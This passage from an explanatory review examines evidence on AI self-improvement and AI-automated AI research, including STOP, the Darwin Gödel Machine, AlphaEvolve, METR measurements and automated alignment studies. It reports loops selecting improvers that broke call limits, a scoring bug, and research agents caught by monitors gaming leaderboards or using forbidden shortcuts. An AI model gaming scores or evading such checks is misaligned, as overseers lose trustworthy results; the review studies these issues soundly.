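2. Each new version tries to improve solutions to some practice problems, and its score is the average score of the solutions it produces.
3. The version with the highest score becomes the current improver, and the process starts again.

Only the improver's code changes. The language model, the practice problems and the scoring stay fixed.

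The main practice problem uses strings of ten bits. A hidden rule labels each string by whether it has an odd number of 1s in certain positions, but some of the labels are wrong. A solution must predict the labels of new strings. With GPT-4, the original improver scored about 61%, and the average over five runs rose during the first three rounds. With the weaker GPT-3.5, the original improver scored 65%, but the average then fell, and only 3 of 25 runs gained at least 3%. Scores also fell with Mixtral, another weaker model, though more gradually.

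GPT-3.5 often proposed sensible ideas and then wrote faulty code for them. One of its strategies replaced random bits of text in a few lines of a program. Short solutions often still worked after this, but the improver's own code was longer and more likely to break. The same loop could therefore make the improver better or worse, depending on which language model it used.

Zelikman and colleagues also tested one of the better improvers, after four rounds, on five kinds of problem it had not practised. It beat the original on all five, but the gains varied widely. On a classic puzzle, finding true-or-false values that satisfy a long list of conditions, the score rose from 21% to 75%. On a problem about assigning facilities to locations, it rose only from 20.6% to 22.1%. The improver had acquired search methods that were useful beyond the practice problem, such as keeping several good solutions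 and varying them. GPT-4 had learned many of these from textbooks, but it also proposed a scaffold similar to one that researchers published only after its training data ended.

The researchers had to set up the scoring carefully. In one early version, the model's code returned its predictions in an unexpected format, and the scoring program reported an accuracy of over 1,000%. When the researchers didn't strictly enforce limits on how often an improver could call the model, versions that exceeded the limits scored higher, so the loop selected them.

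In 2023, STOP worked on the process of improvement, which is what the top of the five-level scale describes. But Zelikman and colleagues doubted that its scaffolds were better than those experts write by hand, and they didn't call it full recursive self-improvement because the model never changes. Three rounds are also too few to show where the gains would level off.

### The Darwin Gödel Machine

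More than twenty years ago, the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed a "Gödel machine", a program that would change its own code only after proving the change was an improvement. Such proofs are rarely possible in practice, so *Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) replaced the proof with a test.

Their system starts with a single coding agent, which has one tool for running commands and another for editing files. In each round, the system picks an agent from an archive of working agents. It favours those with high scores and few offspring, but it can pick any of them. The chosen agent examines the logs of its own attempts at a coding benchmark, proposes a new feature and writes it into a copy of its own code. The system then tests the new agent on the benchmark and adds it to the archive if it can still edit code, even if it scored lower than its parent.

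Zhang and colleagues ran this for 80 rounds, with Claude 3.5 Sonnet making the changes. The model's weights and the rules for choosing parents and keeping the archive stayed fixed. On SWE-bench Verified, a set of faults in real Python projects, the score rose from 20% to 50%. On Polyglot, which covers several programming languages, it rose from 14.2% to 30.7%. The agents had added more precise ways to view and edit files, and a procedure for attempting a task several times and having a model choose the best attempt.

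The starting agent was deliberately basic, so part of this gain only recovered what human designers had already worked out. On SWE-bench, the final agent was about as good as the best open-source agent with reproducible results and worse than the best closed-source agents. It did much better than Aider on Polyglot, although Aider's developers had been testing their agent against that benchmark for over a year.

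Picking the highest scorer among many agents also favours lucky ones. With 200 tasks and a true success rate of 50%, a score would typically be off by about 3.5 percentage points, so luck could explain a few points of the rise on SWE-bench but not 30. The transfer tests support this. The agent that evolved on SWE-bench scored 28.9% on Polyglot, about twice the starting agent's score. The agent that evolved on Polyglot had a smaller gain on SWE-bench, from 20% to 24.5%. An agent that had evolved only on Python tasks also did well in other programming languages.

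The improvements also worked with other models. With OpenAI's o3-mini, the starting agent scored 23% on SWE-bench and the evolved one 33%. With Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the scores were 19% and 59.5%. The newer Claude model was no better than the older one in the basic scaffold, but it was 9.5 points better in the evolved one. A better scaffold can therefore increase the gain from a better model, which matters if both are improving.

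Two comparison runs tested which parts of the system were necessary. In one, the original agent made all the changes, so the agents it modified got better at coding but it did not get better at modifying them. Scores rose at first but soon levelled off. In the other, the system kept no archive and always modified its latest working version, so a bad change made later improvements harder. In the full system, the line leading to the best SWE-bench agent twice passed through agents that scored worse than their parents. A system that kept only immediate improvements would have dropped that line.

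### Whether the improver got better

The run with the unchanging original agent is the most relevant to compounding, and it suggests that later agents were better at improving agents. But they also had better code to start from, so they might have produced better agents without being better at making changes. *Auditing the Product, Not the Recursion* (Chen, Zhu and Zheng, 2026) describes a way to separate these explanations. Researchers give the earlier and later improvers the same starting system and budget, then compare what each produces.

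Few studies directly test whether an AI system's new improvement procedure works better than its old one. Chen and colleagues examined 114 studies and found 26 that claimed a better improvement procedure. Of these, 23 reported some related comparison, but only 4 compared the earlier and later procedures from identical starting points with equal budgets. Among the 90 studies that described their systems as recursively self-improving, only 22% evaluated two or more repeats of the whole improvement loop. The claims may still be true, but most of the published evidence is about how well the final system performs.

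The amount of computation the search needs raises another doubt. One run of the Darwin Gödel Machine on SWE-bench takes about two weeks, and a user could instead use the same computing power to let the original agent make more attempts at each task. *Dalek* (2026) cites a study that made this kind of comparison for systems that evolve their own scaffolds. With equal computing budgets, these systems did not consistently beat using more computation on each task, and their gains carried over to new tasks only to a limited extent. An evolved scaffold can still be worth the computation if people use it often enough, since the search only has to be run once.

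The survey *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) describes two later systems. The Huxley-Gödel Machine guides its search partly by how productive an agent's whole line of descendants is, and Live-SWE-agent rewrites its tools while working on a task. The Darwin Gödel Machine couldn't edit its own archive or selection rules, but in Hyperagents, a later system, the procedure for making modifications can itself be edited. *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026) attributes gains in several domains to this approach.

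Gains from scaffold changes can also run out. *Harness Evolution Hits a Ceiling* (2026), which uses "harness" to mean scaffold, includes the log of a 13-round run with a small model, Qwen3.5-4B. The score on 48 development tasks rose from 0.156 to 0.204 in the first round, then to 0.221 and 0.225. The evaluator rejected every change in the next two rounds. Progress resumed when the system began to edit its tools as well as its instructions. Still, a scaffold can only use abilities that the model has, and the paper also examines when it becomes better to train the weights instead.

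### AlphaEvolve

Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve usually works on other people's programs instead of its own. *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025) describes a population of programs, each a possible solution to a problem. A language model changes some of the better ones, and an evaluator scores the results. *Adapting AlphaEvolve to Optimize Fully Homomorphic Encryption on TPUs* (2026), which applies the system to code for Google's own AI chips, adds that only correct programs with high scores go back into the population. The system also keeps some variety among the programs so the search doesn't settle too early on one approach.

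People provide AlphaEvolve's instructions, first program and evaluator. AlphaEvolve changes the candidate programs, while its language model and procedure stay fixed. This puts it near the bottom of the five-level scale, because it improves something that people chose.

Setting up the evaluator can be most of the work. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026) studied experts who used AlphaEvolve for mathematics. The experts spent many months finding out which constraints they had left unstated and which scoring rules would guide the system to valid solutions. Often they could see what was wrong with their instructions only after looking at the first results.

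AlphaEvolve has produced savings in the systems Google uses to build AI. *Towards Scientific Intelligence* (2025) lists data-centre scheduling, circuit design and matrix-multiplication code among AlphaEvolve's applications. In a 2025 white paper, Google DeepMind reported that a scheduling rule found by AlphaEvolve recovered an average of 0.7% of Google's computing resources worldwide. AlphaEvolve also made one piece of matrix-multiplication code 23% faster, which cut the training time of Google's Gemini models by 1%, and simplified an arithmetic circuit for a future Google chip.

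Code that runs 23% faster takes about 19% less time. If this speedup shortened the whole training run by 1%, the code must have accounted for only about 5% of the run, so even making it instant would save no more than about 5%. AlphaEvolve runs on Gemini models, so the saving feeds back into the system that produced it. But a 1% saving on a three-month training run brings the next model forward by only about a day. Google would need many such improvements, in many parts of the process, before it could develop models much faster.

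Once a program runs nearly as fast as its hardware allows, AlphaEvolve can work on another, but people have to choose that program and write a new evaluator for it.

### Loops that train a model

In 2026 several groups had agents change a model's weights, also called parameters. In *A-Evolve-Training*, Shi, He and colleagues (2026), all at Amazon, used agents to train a version of Nvidia's Nemotron with 30 billion parameters. The agents worked on post-training, the further training a model receives after it has learned to predict text. The model had to solve puzzles by working out a hidden rule, such as how one string of bits turns into another.

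People first prepared and checked a working package with the starting model, the data, the training code and the tests. Each round then went as follows:

1. Eight identical agents each received a fresh copy of the package. One trained the model without changes, to show how much scores varied by chance.
2. The other seven each explored a different kind of change, such as the mix of training data or the training schedule. They edited the code, ran the training, fixed errors and reported the scores.
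3. Another agent combined the reports with scores from the public leaderboard of an Nvidia competition.
4. A further agent used this summary to rewrite the search policy for the next round, which listed recommended settings, promising directions and dead ends. It could not change the basic rules it worked under.

| Round | Internal test score | Leaderboard score | Main approach |
|---|---|---|---|
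| Start | 0.79 | 0.80 | package prepared by people |
| 1 | 0.82 | 0.82 | better basic training settings |
| 2 | 0.84 | 0.84 | combining earlier improvements |
| 3 | 0.93 | 0.85 | extra training on the weakest type of puzzle |
| 4 | 0.89 | 0.86 | rebalancing the training data |

The agents' model came eighth out of about 4,000 on the leaderboard, where the best human entry scored 0.87. No person intervened during the four rounds. In the third round, the agents raised the internal score by 0.09 but the leaderboard score by only 0.01. The policy-writing agent then stopped asking for higher internal scores and instead asked for changes that might lower them but improve the leaderboard score. Shi and colleagues interpret this as the system discovering that its internal score was misleading.

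This is useful research judgement, but the system could make it only because it had a second, more reliable measure, the leaderboard, and its fixed rules already required it to trust the leaderboard over the internal test. The leaderboard also guided the search, so the final 0.86 isn't fully independent. Chen and colleagues describe what can happen when a loop has no measure that reflects the real goal. In one robotics study, changes to a robot's skills kept passing their tests, but the robot never succeeded at the task.

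A-Evolve-Training changes weights, but it does not produce a series of models that each improve on the last. Every round starts from the same model and the same package, and the newly trained model never becomes one of the agents doing the research. Only the search policy carries over. Shi and colleagues first tried having specialised agents build on one another's unfinished work, but this failed because uncontrolled variations accumulated along with the improvements. They solved the problem by restarting each round from the same point, which also prevents the kind of accumulation that recursive self-improvement would need.

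The system ranks fairly high on the five-level scale because it diagnoses weaknesses, decides what to try and revises part of its own search process. Its leaderboard gains were 0.02, 0.02, 0.01 and 0.01, which looks like levelling off, although the scores were close to the best any person had achieved. Shi and colleagues ran the campaign only once. They later applied the system to models with 120 billion and 550 billion parameters, but had no human results to compare with.

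Other experiments of this kind have produced smaller or more uneven gains. In *EvoMaster* (2026), an agent trained a model with 4 billion parameters to answer difficult science questions. The first version copied the instructions instead of answering and scored zero on a small trial. The agent noticed its mistake, changed the format of the training examples and ended with a model that scored 30.13%. Guessing would score 25% on these four-option questions, so the model had learned little more than how to give an answer.

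*ABot-ER* (2026) reports six rounds of training for a model that reasons about physical scenes. The later rounds brought small gains in some skills and losses in others. Compared with the model from the sixth round, the released version scored 0.93 points higher at locating objects and the places to act on them, but 3.96 points lower at organising long sequences of actions. A loop that judged changes by a single score could have kept a change like this without anyone noticing the loss.

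### Bentley's objection

Peter Bentley, a professor of digital biology at University College London, told Live Science that it is "nonsense" to expect AI systems to start producing better and better AI by themselves. He pointed out that self-improving programs have existed for decades in evolutionary computation and reinforcement learning. In his view, a system can't recursively improve itself unless it can also improve its training and hardware and test the results exhaustively in the real world.

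John Thickstun, a computer scientist at Cornell University, says in the Los Angeles Times' *Will AI models achieve the ability to improve autonomously?* (2026) that people have for years used one generation of models to help write the code for the next. He says attempts to have models train and improve new AI systems have brought minor gains but no big creative leaps. In the same article, Anthony Aguirre of the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that warns about the dangers of advanced AI, replies that companies are now much closer to such leaps.

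Jeff Clune, a computer scientist at the University of British Columbia who co-wrote the Darwin Gödel Machine paper, had already made a more general case for optimism in *Is It Really Possible That AI Will Soon Go “Foom”?* (Schlak, 2026). He compares self-improving AI today with image generation before 2016, which produced poor pictures but became startlingly realistic within a few years. He says that solutions to all the obstacles exist and only need refining. Clune has a financial interest, since he co-founded Recursive Superintelligence, which has raised more than $650 million to build self-improving AI.

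The comparison with image generation shows that a technology can improve quickly after a weak start, but many weak technologies stay weak. Clune's own experiment is a better answer to Bentley's point about age. Traditional evolutionary programs make mostly random changes, whereas the agents in the Darwin Gödel Machine read their logs and write features to fix particular failures. STOP shows how much the source of changes matters, because an old kind of search loop improved its own code with GPT-4 and damaged it with GPT-3.5. The loop's age is therefore weak evidence of what it can do with a much better source of changes.

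Bentley's list of missing parts is harder to answer. A-Evolve-Training supplies part of the training, since it did weeks of post-training work without help, but it started with a model that other people had built. AlphaEvolve has improved a circuit, which is a very small part of designing and manufacturing a chip. None of these systems tested its results extensively outside a computer. Schmidhuber, who is far more optimistic than Bentley, also thinks hardware matters. He told Schlak that the real leap will come when robots can operate the machines and tools that only people can use now, and so build more robots.

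Building a new model also involves jobs that don't resemble a benchmark. The Hindustan Times' *Will artificial intelligence soon escape human control?* gives the example of negotiating for a collection of scientific papers that nobody has digitised. *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026) compares AI self-improvement with attempts to create self-replicating life from ordinary chemistry. After seventy years, chemists have made many of the components but no living system. Improving parts of an AI system under human direction could likewise be very different from creating a process that sustains itself.

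These are good reasons to doubt that AI systems will soon do everything alone, but weaker reasons to dismiss AI as a tool for building AI. People can supply the chips, the data and the real-world tests while AI systems speed up the rest, and the improvements could still compound.

Zitong Yang, who wrote his Stanford doctoral thesis on self-improving AI before joining OpenAI, sees a different gap. He told Schlak that people still decide which part of the code an AI system should improve, and that AI is not yet good enough at judging its own results. A system that can't tell whether its latest change was good might stop after one round. The experiments fit this diagnosis well, since GPT-4, the coding agents and AlphaEvolve could all produce useful changes, but in each case people had chosen the tests used to decide which changes to keep.

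## Tests of whether AI can do or speed up AI research

AI could speed up AI research by helping researchers work faster or by doing parts of the research itself. Evidence for one is only weak evidence for the other. An assistant may save a developer hours even if it could never finish the project alone. If people have to check everything an agent did, it may save no time even when it completes a project without help.

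### Whether AI makes developers faster

*Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) describes a randomised trial that METR ran with 16 open-source developers. The developers worked on large projects to which they had contributed for five years on average. They listed real faults to fix and features to add, and forecast how long each task would take with and without AI. METR then randomly allowed or disallowed AI for each task, with equal probability. When AI was allowed, most developers used Cursor, a code editor with AI built in, with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet. They completed 246 tasks, which took about two hours each.

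The developers defined the tasks before the coin toss, so AI could change only how long the tasks took. But in studies that count lines of code or finished changes, AI can raise those counts just by writing longer code or splitting the work into smaller pieces.

The tasks took 19% longer with AI. The developers had expected AI to cut their time by 24%, and after the study they still believed it had cut it by 20%. Experts in economics and machine learning also predicted savings, of 39% and 38% respectively.

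The conditions were difficult for an AI assistant because the projects averaged over a million lines of code and had strict standards, the developers knew them thoroughly, and fewer than half of the developers had used Cursor before. Becker and colleagues say the result doesn't show that AI is useless in other settings or that later tools would slow the same people down. The developers' mistaken belief may matter for longer than the slowdown, because much of the evidence from AI companies consists of employees' estimates of their own productivity.

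METR (2026) started a second trial in August 2025, with newer tools and 57 developers, ten of whom had taken part in the first.

| Developers | Tools | Change in time with AI | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| First trial (16) | early 2025 | +19% | +2% to +39% |
| Second trial, returning (10) | from August 2025 | −18% | −38% to +9% |
| Second trial, new (47) | from August 2025 | −4% | −15% to +9% |

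The new estimates suggest that AI saves time, but both intervals include zero, and METR considers the data unreliable. Some developers refused to take part because they didn't want to do half of their work without AI. METR had also lowered the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which probably put off others. Between 30% and 50% of participants said they held back some tasks because they didn't want to do them without AI. One avoided any task that would take him twenty hours if AI could finish it in two.

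Leaving out such tasks can hide a large effect. Suppose a developer has nine two-hour tasks on which AI makes no difference, and one twenty-hour task that AI reduces to two hours. All ten would take 38 hours without AI and 20 with it, a saving of 47%. If the developer withholds the long task, the trial shows no saving. METR therefore thinks its estimates are probably a lower bound, and that developers were faster with AI in early 2026 than a year before. It also found that people who run several agents at once can't easily say how long a task took, since they work on something else while they wait.

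Surveys avoid some of these problems, but METR (2026) warns in a report on its own survey that people have trouble answering complicated questions about quantities. METR asked separately about speed and about the value of what people produce. The two can differ a lot if AI mainly leads people to do work they would otherwise have skipped as not worth the time.

METR has since studied AI researchers more directly, during 11 weeks of access to Anthropic's internal data. It reported in November 2026 that benchmark scores for Anthropic's models had been rising 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* METR's range for this speed-up is 1.3 to 3 times. People still controlled the research, and much of the gain came from using AI as an assistant. METR's best guess is that AI accounts for about 80%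 of the speed-up, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence for that estimate from the public version of the report, according to 80,000 Hours' *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*

This is much closer to the question than a trial with open-source developers, but it isn't an experiment, because there is no comparison group at Anthropic working without AI. METR's staff disagree about how to make such estimates. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, infers from the growth in Anthropic's code that coding agents alone have more than doubled what a researcher there gets done, but notes that colleagues dispute his conclusion. Even if the pace has doubled, that could be a one-off jump from handing work to AI.

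### METR's time horizon

METR also measures what an agent can do by itself. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) introduced the "50% time horizon", which is how long a skilled person takes to do tasks that an agent completes with a 50% success rate.

METR first hires professionals to do a large set of tasks, mainly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. The length of a task is usually the average time of those who succeeded. An agent then attempts every task six times, and METR fits a curve to the results. One way to write this curve is

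p = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^b),

where p is the agent's chance of success, t is the length of the task for a person, h is the horizon, and b is how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, p is one half. With a horizon of two hours and b = 1, the agent would complete 80% of half-hour tasks and 20% of eight-hour tasks.

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that a time horizon measures how difficult the tasks are, based on how long they take people, and not how long an agent can work without direction, as the name might suggest. Agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete, so one might finish a two-hour task in half an hour. Another agent could run for a week and achieve nothing. People also write the instructions and the scoring in advance, so a long horizon is little evidence of whether an agent could decide what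 to work on.

The human times come from people who are new to the task, like a newly hired contractor. Someone who already knew the code might need much less time. This may partly explain why agents with fairly long time horizons failed to help developers who had spent five years on their projects.

The 2025 paper found that the horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019. METR enlarged the set of tasks in January 2026 and then put the doubling time at 131 days since 2023, or 89 days counting from 2024 (METR 2026). GPT-4, released in March 2023, had a horizon of about three and a half minutes. Claude Mythos Preview, which METR evaluated three years later, had a horizon of at least 16 hours. That is about eight doublings, or one every four and a half months.

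METR says that values above 16 hours are unreliable with that set of tasks. Estimating the task length at which an agent's success rate falls to 50% requires many tasks that are too hard for the agent and many that are easy. If the agent completes most of the longest tasks, the 50% point falls at lengths where the set has few tasks or none, and a few results can change the estimate a lot. "At least 16 hours" therefore means that the tasks were nearly too easy to measure the agent's ability.

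Later analyses suggest that the trend is more reliable than the individual values. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, allowed for errors in the human times, which METR treats as exact. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis, but a systematic error in the human times could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. The doubling time is less affected because an error that doubles every horizon leaves the time between doublings unchanged.

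However, some doublings are harder than others. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that tasks of 2 to 30 minutes are almost equally difficult for AI. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold gains. Some of the rapid growth after GPT-4 probably took less improvement than the graph suggests, and more recent doublings took more.

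The horizon also depends heavily on the kind of work. In a note on the measure's limitations, METR (2026) reports horizons 40 to 100 times shorter for operating a computer by looking at the screen, partly because the models interpret images poorly. METR built the measure for a few kinds of work, so even a very long horizon would not show that an agent is general in Morris and colleagues' sense.

The technology writer Ramez Naam makes a related criticism in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*. He argues that data on how OpenAI and Google use AI internally show much shorter time horizons than METR's benchmark does. At an 80% success rate, he says, the horizon for real tasks at OpenAI grew far more slowly between June and October than the METR trend would predict. METR partly agrees, having found that agents do worse on messier tasks, and much worse when people judge the whole result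 instead of running an automatic test.

METR tried to address both problems in new measurements published in November 2026. It added much longer tasks and more open-ended ones, and found that some abilities were still growing exponentially, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) presents evidence on public models' ability to do AI research.

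### Writing a paper that reviewers accept

Research papers can't be tested automatically, so some developers have used peer review to evaluate them. The AI Scientist-v2, a system from the company Sakana AI and its academic partners, generates an idea, runs the experiments and writes the paper. In 2025, its developers submitted three of its papers to a workshop at a leading machine-learning conference, where the reviewers did not know which papers were AI-generated. One paper scored above the acceptance threshold in the first round, and the developers withdrew it, as they had agreed beforehand.

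The workshop accepted about 70% of submissions, and workshops generally have lower standards than the main conference. If each of the three papers had a 70% chance of acceptance, the probability of at least one acceptance was 1 − 0.3³, or about 97%. One acceptance out of three therefore gives no reason to think that the system was better than an ordinary contributor to the workshop. It does show that an AI system could take a small project from idea to readable paper, which was new.

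*Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) gives other reasons not to rely on peer review. When two committees at NeurIPS, a major AI conference, reviewed the same papers, they disagreed on about a quarter of the decisions, and a second committee would have rejected about half of the accepted papers. AI-generated papers are also cheap to produce, so a developer can submit many and announce only those that are accepted.

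### Shadow evaluations

Kirgis and colleagues used better-informed reviewers instead. They took the central questions of two NeurIPS submissions that were not yet public, gave each question to an agent, and asked the paper's authors to grade the result. They call this a "shadow evaluation" because the agent works on the same question as the authors without seeing their paper. The agent can't look up the answer. The authors have spent months on the problem, so they notice weaknesses that an ordinary reviewer might miss.

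One question was whether the personalities that language models display can be broken down into separate traits and controlled by changing the models' weights. The other was how to build an alarm for a model that makes predictions from tables of data. The alarm should go off when changes in the data make the model less accurate, but not when the changes are harmless.

Each agent ran on Claude Opus 4.8 and had six days, $3,000 of credit for using the model, additional credit for running experiments on GPUs, and full internet access. It could create other agents to help and send its drafts to AI reviewers.

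The agents did all the engineering. They reviewed the literature, repaired crashing machines, ran hundreds of experiments and produced complete papers. People stepped in mainly to fix a fault in the scaffold, extend the deadline and ask for clearer writing. The agents' first hypotheses resembled the ones the authors had started with. The agents were also fairly honest. Kirgis and colleagues found no case in which an agent hid or misrepresented results to support a more attractive conclusion, and when helper agents misreported something, the main agent caught it.

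The authors nevertheless rejected both papers, with scores of 2 and 1 out of 6. The agents had tested good ideas on small or artificial datasets and given up on them when the tests failed. In the personality project, the agent planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five. In the other project, it discarded six approaches in the first 14 hours and never tried another, with 110 hours left. It then argued that no alarm could usefully draw on the model's inner workings. Viet Nguyen, one of the authors who graded it, called this "a huge leap" from a few failed attempts.

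The AI reviewers had noticed many of the same problems. In about fifteen rounds of revision, the agent's own reviewer never recommended acceptance. The agents responded by adding qualifications and making smaller claims instead of starting again. Both agents finished with more than half of their model credit unspent, and both papers were longer than the conference allows.

A longer deadline might not have helped much, because the agents used so little of their resources. Kirgis and colleagues also repeated the second project with GPT-5.6 Sol in OpenAI's own scaffold. This agent spent the whole $3,000 in just over two days, but it too ran inadequate experiments and produced nothing new.

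Two questions are a very small sample, and both came from work meant for a top conference, which many human researchers would also fail to get into. No human team tried the same questions in six days, so the evaluation doesn't show how the agents compare with people under the same deadline. The reviewers had their own preferred answers and knew that an AI system had written the papers. The instructions required a paper, which may have led the agents to write up a failure. Kirgis and colleagues disclose that some of them were already known for doubting that runaway self-improvement is near. They have published the reviews, and the logs for the project that is now public, so that others can check their interpretation.

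### Automated alignment researchers

Agents got much better results in another study, *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (2026), which gave them a research problem with a score. The problem came from alignment, the effort to make AI systems behave as people intend. Chen, Wen and Kirchner chose ten failures that existing benchmarks can measure, including deception, flattering agreement with the user, and obeying disguised harmful requests.

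For each failure, five agents worked in parallel for up to 48 hours on a small language model:

1. An agent read a survey of earlier research and the other agents' results, then chose a training method and described it in a short paper.
2. A monitoring program checked the code for forbidden shortcuts, such as training on the benchmark's own questions.
3. The agent trained the model for about 30 minutes on one processor.
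4. A separate program scored the trained model and posted the result to a shared leaderboard.

A method's score on each benchmark is the share of the gap it closes between the untrained model's result and a perfect one. A model that goes from 60% to 80% has closed half the gap. The agents tried to raise the geometric mean of these shares over three to five benchmarks, which is lower than the ordinary average when results are uneven. A method that closed 90% of the gap on one benchmark and 10% on another would score √(0.9 × 0.1) = 0.3, instead of 0.5. The system also rejected methods that made the model clearly worse at mathematics, general knowledge or following instructions.

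The best methods reduced all ten failures. They also worked on a benchmark the agents never saw and on models up to 4.7 times as large, so the agents had found more than tricks for particular tests.

For comparison, 28 researchers with an average of two and a half years in AI safety proposed 30 methods for seven of the failures, spending up to eight hours on each. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, after an average of 6.4 hours of searching. But the researchers had to submit their ideas without testing them, while the agents could test a method, see the score and improve it. The agents' best score is also the highest of roughly 150. If 150 methods were equally good and their scores differed only by random error, the highest score would typically be about 2.6 standard deviations too high. Chen, Wen and Kirchner mention both problems and don't treat the result as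 a direct comparison.

A fairer comparison in the same study used 30 runs in which the agents started from a human idea and 30 in which they chose their own direction. Both sets of runs did about equally well. Once people had defined the failure and the score, their advice on how to raise the score added little.

The agents weren't especially original. Of their methods against flattery, 98% were versions of one known approach. The monitors caught cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts. Most of these agents had resubmitted the same method to try for a higher score by chance.

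In another test, Claude Sonnet 5 worked on an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, a slightly more capable model. In about 60 hours, it raised the model's score on an alignment audit to 65%, close to the 72% scored by the version Anthropic released after full alignment training. An AI system therefore did part of the work of producing a better one, but the part was narrow, since Sonnet could only create training data and the final score came from the same kind of audit whose score Sonnet had been trying to raise.

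### Knowing when to give up

The main agents in both studies ran on Claude Opus 4.8, so the gap between the results can't be due to a weaker model. The scaffolds and budgets differed, but the most important difference was probably that Chen, Wen and Kirchner's agents had a leaderboard, which showed within the hour when they had chosen a poor method. On two of the failures, they switched to a different kind of training once it scored better. Kirgis and colleagues' agents had to judge for themselves whether a failed experiment meant that the idea was bad or the experiment was too small, and they often judged wrongly.

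A good evaluator for research papers might therefore help a lot. The AI reviewers in the shadow evaluations rightly rejected both papers, and a developer could use such reviewers to train better research agents. But because both papers were poor, Kirgis and colleagues can't tell whether the reviewers recognised quality or would have rejected any paper.

A mistaken evaluator could be worse than none. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) warns that on tasks people can't easily check, automated research may look convincing but contain systematic errors that neither people nor agents notice. Chen, Wen and Kirchner accept that their results may not carry over to such tasks.

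How much agents' poor judgement limits the speed of AI research depends on how much of that research has a usable score, which Kirgis and colleagues say they don't know. Agents could still speed it up a lot if most progress comes from raising scores that people have already chosen, but if progress depends on choosing the right question, that choice is the bottleneck.

### How quickly the results have dated

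The results of these tests can go out of date quickly, so the date of the tools matters when citing them. METR published the slowdown in July 2025, but the trial it began a month later suggested a speedup. Its task set, which it first described in March 2025 and later enlarged, could no longer measure the best models by May 2026. Before the shadow evaluations, 9 of the 11 collaborators who answered the question expected the agents to get stuck on engineering errors they couldn't fix, yet the agents fixed all but one.

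The weakness in judgement has lasted longer. Newsroom America reports that METR asked models to design new tests of AI systems for its November 2026 update, and its staff considered none of the tests useful. The models were also worse than people at grading philosophical arguments. METR's update and the shadow evaluations are only a few months apart, which is too short a period to show much of a trend. Kirgis and colleagues plan to repeat their evaluation on more papers with newer models, including Claude Opus 5 and, if they can get full access, the Fable model whose AI research abilities Anthropic has restricted.

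## What daily use in companies shows

AI companies know the most about how much AI helps with AI research, because their staff use it for that research every day. Several have published figures since 2024, but the figures are self-reported and measure different things, and the companies have a commercial interest in looking advanced.

### What the laboratories report

Google's figures go back furthest. In October 2024 Sundar Pichai, its chief executive, said that AI generated more than a quarter of the company's new code, which engineers then reviewed and accepted. Google later reported shares of 50% and then 75%.

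Anthropic says that Claude wrote more than 80% of the code merged into the company's main codebase in May 2026, up from a low single-digit percentage before February 2025. The typical engineer there merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. Anthropic warns that this increase almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity, because it measures the quantity of code and not its quality. Google and Anthropic can't be ranked by their percentages of AI-written code, because those percentages depend on choices such as how to count a line that an engineer rewrites after AI has drafted it.

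In September 2026 Anthropic published an index meant to cover all of its AI research and development. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* explains that the index uses a scale by Epoch AI that runs from AL0, where AI has no part in the work, to AL5, where it works without people. At AL3 AI "collaborates", doing large parts of a task under close direction. At AL4 it "leads", completing most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. Claude led 26% of the work in August, up from less than 1% in February. More than 90% of the work was at AL3 or above, and none was at AL5.

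Anthropic based these ratings on Slack messages and other internal records. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* reports the company's warnings that no standard method exists and that having AI evaluate AI's work is risky. If many tasks are just below the line between collaborating and leading, a modest improvement can push them all over it within a few months, so the rise from under 1% to 26% doesn't mean that Claude contributed 26 times as much.

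In the same month, OpenAI claimed in *Research acceleration* (2026) that it now has an "automated research intern", meaning a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. By mid-August, its research staff were running agents for 3.1 eight-hour days for every day of human work. The median researcher used more than $600 worth of AI a day at the prices OpenAI charges customers, and the top tenth used more than $7,000.

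Willison (2026) describes a chart showing that this spending was near zero in February, reached about $150 a day in June and rose steeply from late July. His best guess for the steep rise is that staff had just gained access to the model later released as GPT-6 Astra. A more expensive model would raise spending even if people gave it the same work. Agents' running time is also a poor measure of what they achieve, since an agent can spend all night on a mistake.

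Anthropic also gives each new model the same code for training a small AI system and has it make the code run as fast as possible while still passing fixed correctness checks. In May 2025, Claude Opus 4 made the code about 3 times faster on average. In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview made it about 52 times faster. A skilled researcher would need four to eight hours to make it 4 times faster. Among the figures here, these are the best evidence that the models improved at something AI researchers do. But code that a person can speed up fourfold in a day has a lot of room for improvement, and the code for training large models has much less. For example, AlphaEvolve's faster matrix multiplication cut Gemini's training time by 1%.

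### Why a share of code is not a share of progress

Suppose a team writes 100 lines a day by hand. If AI takes over 80 of those lines, it writes 80% of the lines and the team produces the same amount as before. If people keep writing 100 lines and AI adds 400, AI also writes 80% of the lines, but the team produces five times as much.

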